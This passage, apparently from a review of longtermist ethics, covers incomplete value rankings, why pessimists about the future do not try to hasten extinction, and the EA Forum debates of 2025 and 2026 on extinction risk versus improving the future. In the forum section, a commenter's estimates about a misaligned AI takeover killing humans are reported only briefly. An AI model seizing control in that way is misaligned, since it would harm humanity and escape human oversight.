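Nobody can say whether A or B is better for Bob, so the choice depends on Ann's welfare, which makes A preferable to B. B is preferable to C for the same reason. But C is better for Bob than A whatever happens, and by enough to outweigh Ann's loss, so C is preferable to A. (The names are added for readability.)

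Someone who follows such a ranking can end up with a worse option and gain nothing in return. Suppose they hold A and get three offers in turn: a slightly worse version of A, then B, then C. They foresee that refusing the first offer will leave them with B, which they rank below even the worse version of A. So they accept the first offer, although they could have kept A.

Kollin and colleagues reply that people should compare whole plans, and first discard any plan that at some point chooses an option with clearly worse total consequences. Taking the worse version of A is such a plan, because the person could have waited for C. This rule prevents the loss, but they are not confident that it is the best version. They suspect that it may sometimes fail to recommend gathering information that would make an unclear effect clear. That would be a serious weakness here, since research into the long-term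 future is one of the main things an uncertain person could fund.

### Why pessimists do not try to hasten extinction

If the expected future is bad, the formula appears to imply that we should make extinction more likely. In the *Discussion Thread* of the 2025 debate on the subject, someone raised this with a participant who thought the future was bad on average. The participant answered that making extinction more likely would be hard without breaking good rules, such as not lying and not killing people. Another participant pointed out that a pessimist could persuade people to stop working against extinction without breaking any such rule.

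Pessimists have other reasons to avoid violent or disruptive acts. Such an act would discredit everybody who works on reducing suffering and make it much harder for them to influence how people build AI. As Kowalczyk and Venkatesh warn, it could also easily fail and make a miserable future more likely.

Moral uncertainty also counts against causing extinction to prevent a bad future. The judgement that the future is bad relies on guesses about distant events and on a disputed weight for suffering, and nobody could undo extinction if the judgement were wrong. This isn't decisive for someone who simply maximises expected value, because their estimate of the future's value may be negative even after they allow for their doubts. It is a much stronger reason for someone who gives some weight to other moral views, since nearly all of them condemn killing people.

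Pessimists have a reason to cooperate with optimists even if they don't doubt their own view. In DiGiovanni's example, one group lobbies governments for space exploration while another lobbies against it, and both waste their money. In the model of survival and flourishing, suppose an optimist puts F at 10%, a pessimist puts it at −10%, and both put S at 80%. If one raises S by a percentage point and the other lowers it by a point, S stays the same. If each instead raises F by a point in a way that both approve of, both gain 0.016 by their own estimates. Either would gain only 0.001 by moving S one point in their preferred direction, even without opposition.

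### How people in the field divide

The EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists, held a debate on this choice from 17 to 23 March 2025. Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, put forward the statement that work to make "our extinction" less likely does more good "on the margin" than work to improve the futures in which we survive. "On the margin" meant that users should consider where the next person or donor would do the most good. Users marked their position on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and could explain their vote.

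"Our" referred to all intelligent life that began on Earth, so a world where conscious AI systems had killed every human but lived good lives didn't count as extinction. This confused some voters, and one ignored the definition. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the announcement, guessed that a misaligned AI takeover had only about a one-in-three chance of killing nearly all humans within 100 years. Greenblatt also considered a takeover worse than the complete destruction of life on Earth, because after such destruction aliens might settle the same region of space and use it better. Someone who thought that preventing an AI takeover was the most important work could therefore have voted against the statement.

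The organisers' review, *Best of*, shows the final vote as a chart and gives no totals in its text. The comments are better evidence of people's reasons, although they come only from users who chose to write. Many who favoured preventing extinction did so because they doubted that anyone could predictably improve the long-term future. That doubt doesn't show that the future will be good, and unless we assume it will be, the doubt supports preventing extinction mainly for the sake of people now alive.

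Those on the other side gave more varied reasons. Some thought the future could easily contain more suffering than happiness, and one therefore called the value of reducing extinction risk close to zero. Others expected the future to be good but thought the extinction of all intelligent life, including AI, was very unlikely, and one of them put the probability at about 1% this century. Several placed themselves near the middle because work on AI alignment serves both aims.

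A participant who put the chance of extinction within five years above 50% expected many opponents to change their minds if they accepted that estimate. In MacAskill and Trammell's model, raising F can be worth more than raising S even when the risk is high. With S at 40% and F at 10%, one more point on F is worth 4 times as much as one more point on S. But a high risk may also mean that survival is easier to influence, and if the risk is near, little time remains for slower work on institutions.

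Some users objected to being asked to choose between preventing extinction and increasing the value of futures. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva argued that few projects clearly do one rather than the other, and that debating the trade-off in public could alienate potential allies. The EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) page lists a post in which David Manheim asks whether increasing the value of futures is tractable.

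A year later, the forum debated a narrower question about the quality of the future. Tremlett (2026) asked users in *AGI & Animals Debate Week* whether AGI that goes well for humans will probably go well for animals too, with "probably" meaning a 70% chance. A commenter on *AGI & Animals* (2026) read the final chart as showing a slight majority for "disagree", with a great deal of uncertainty. Votes clustered at "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree", with a large gap at "mostly agree".
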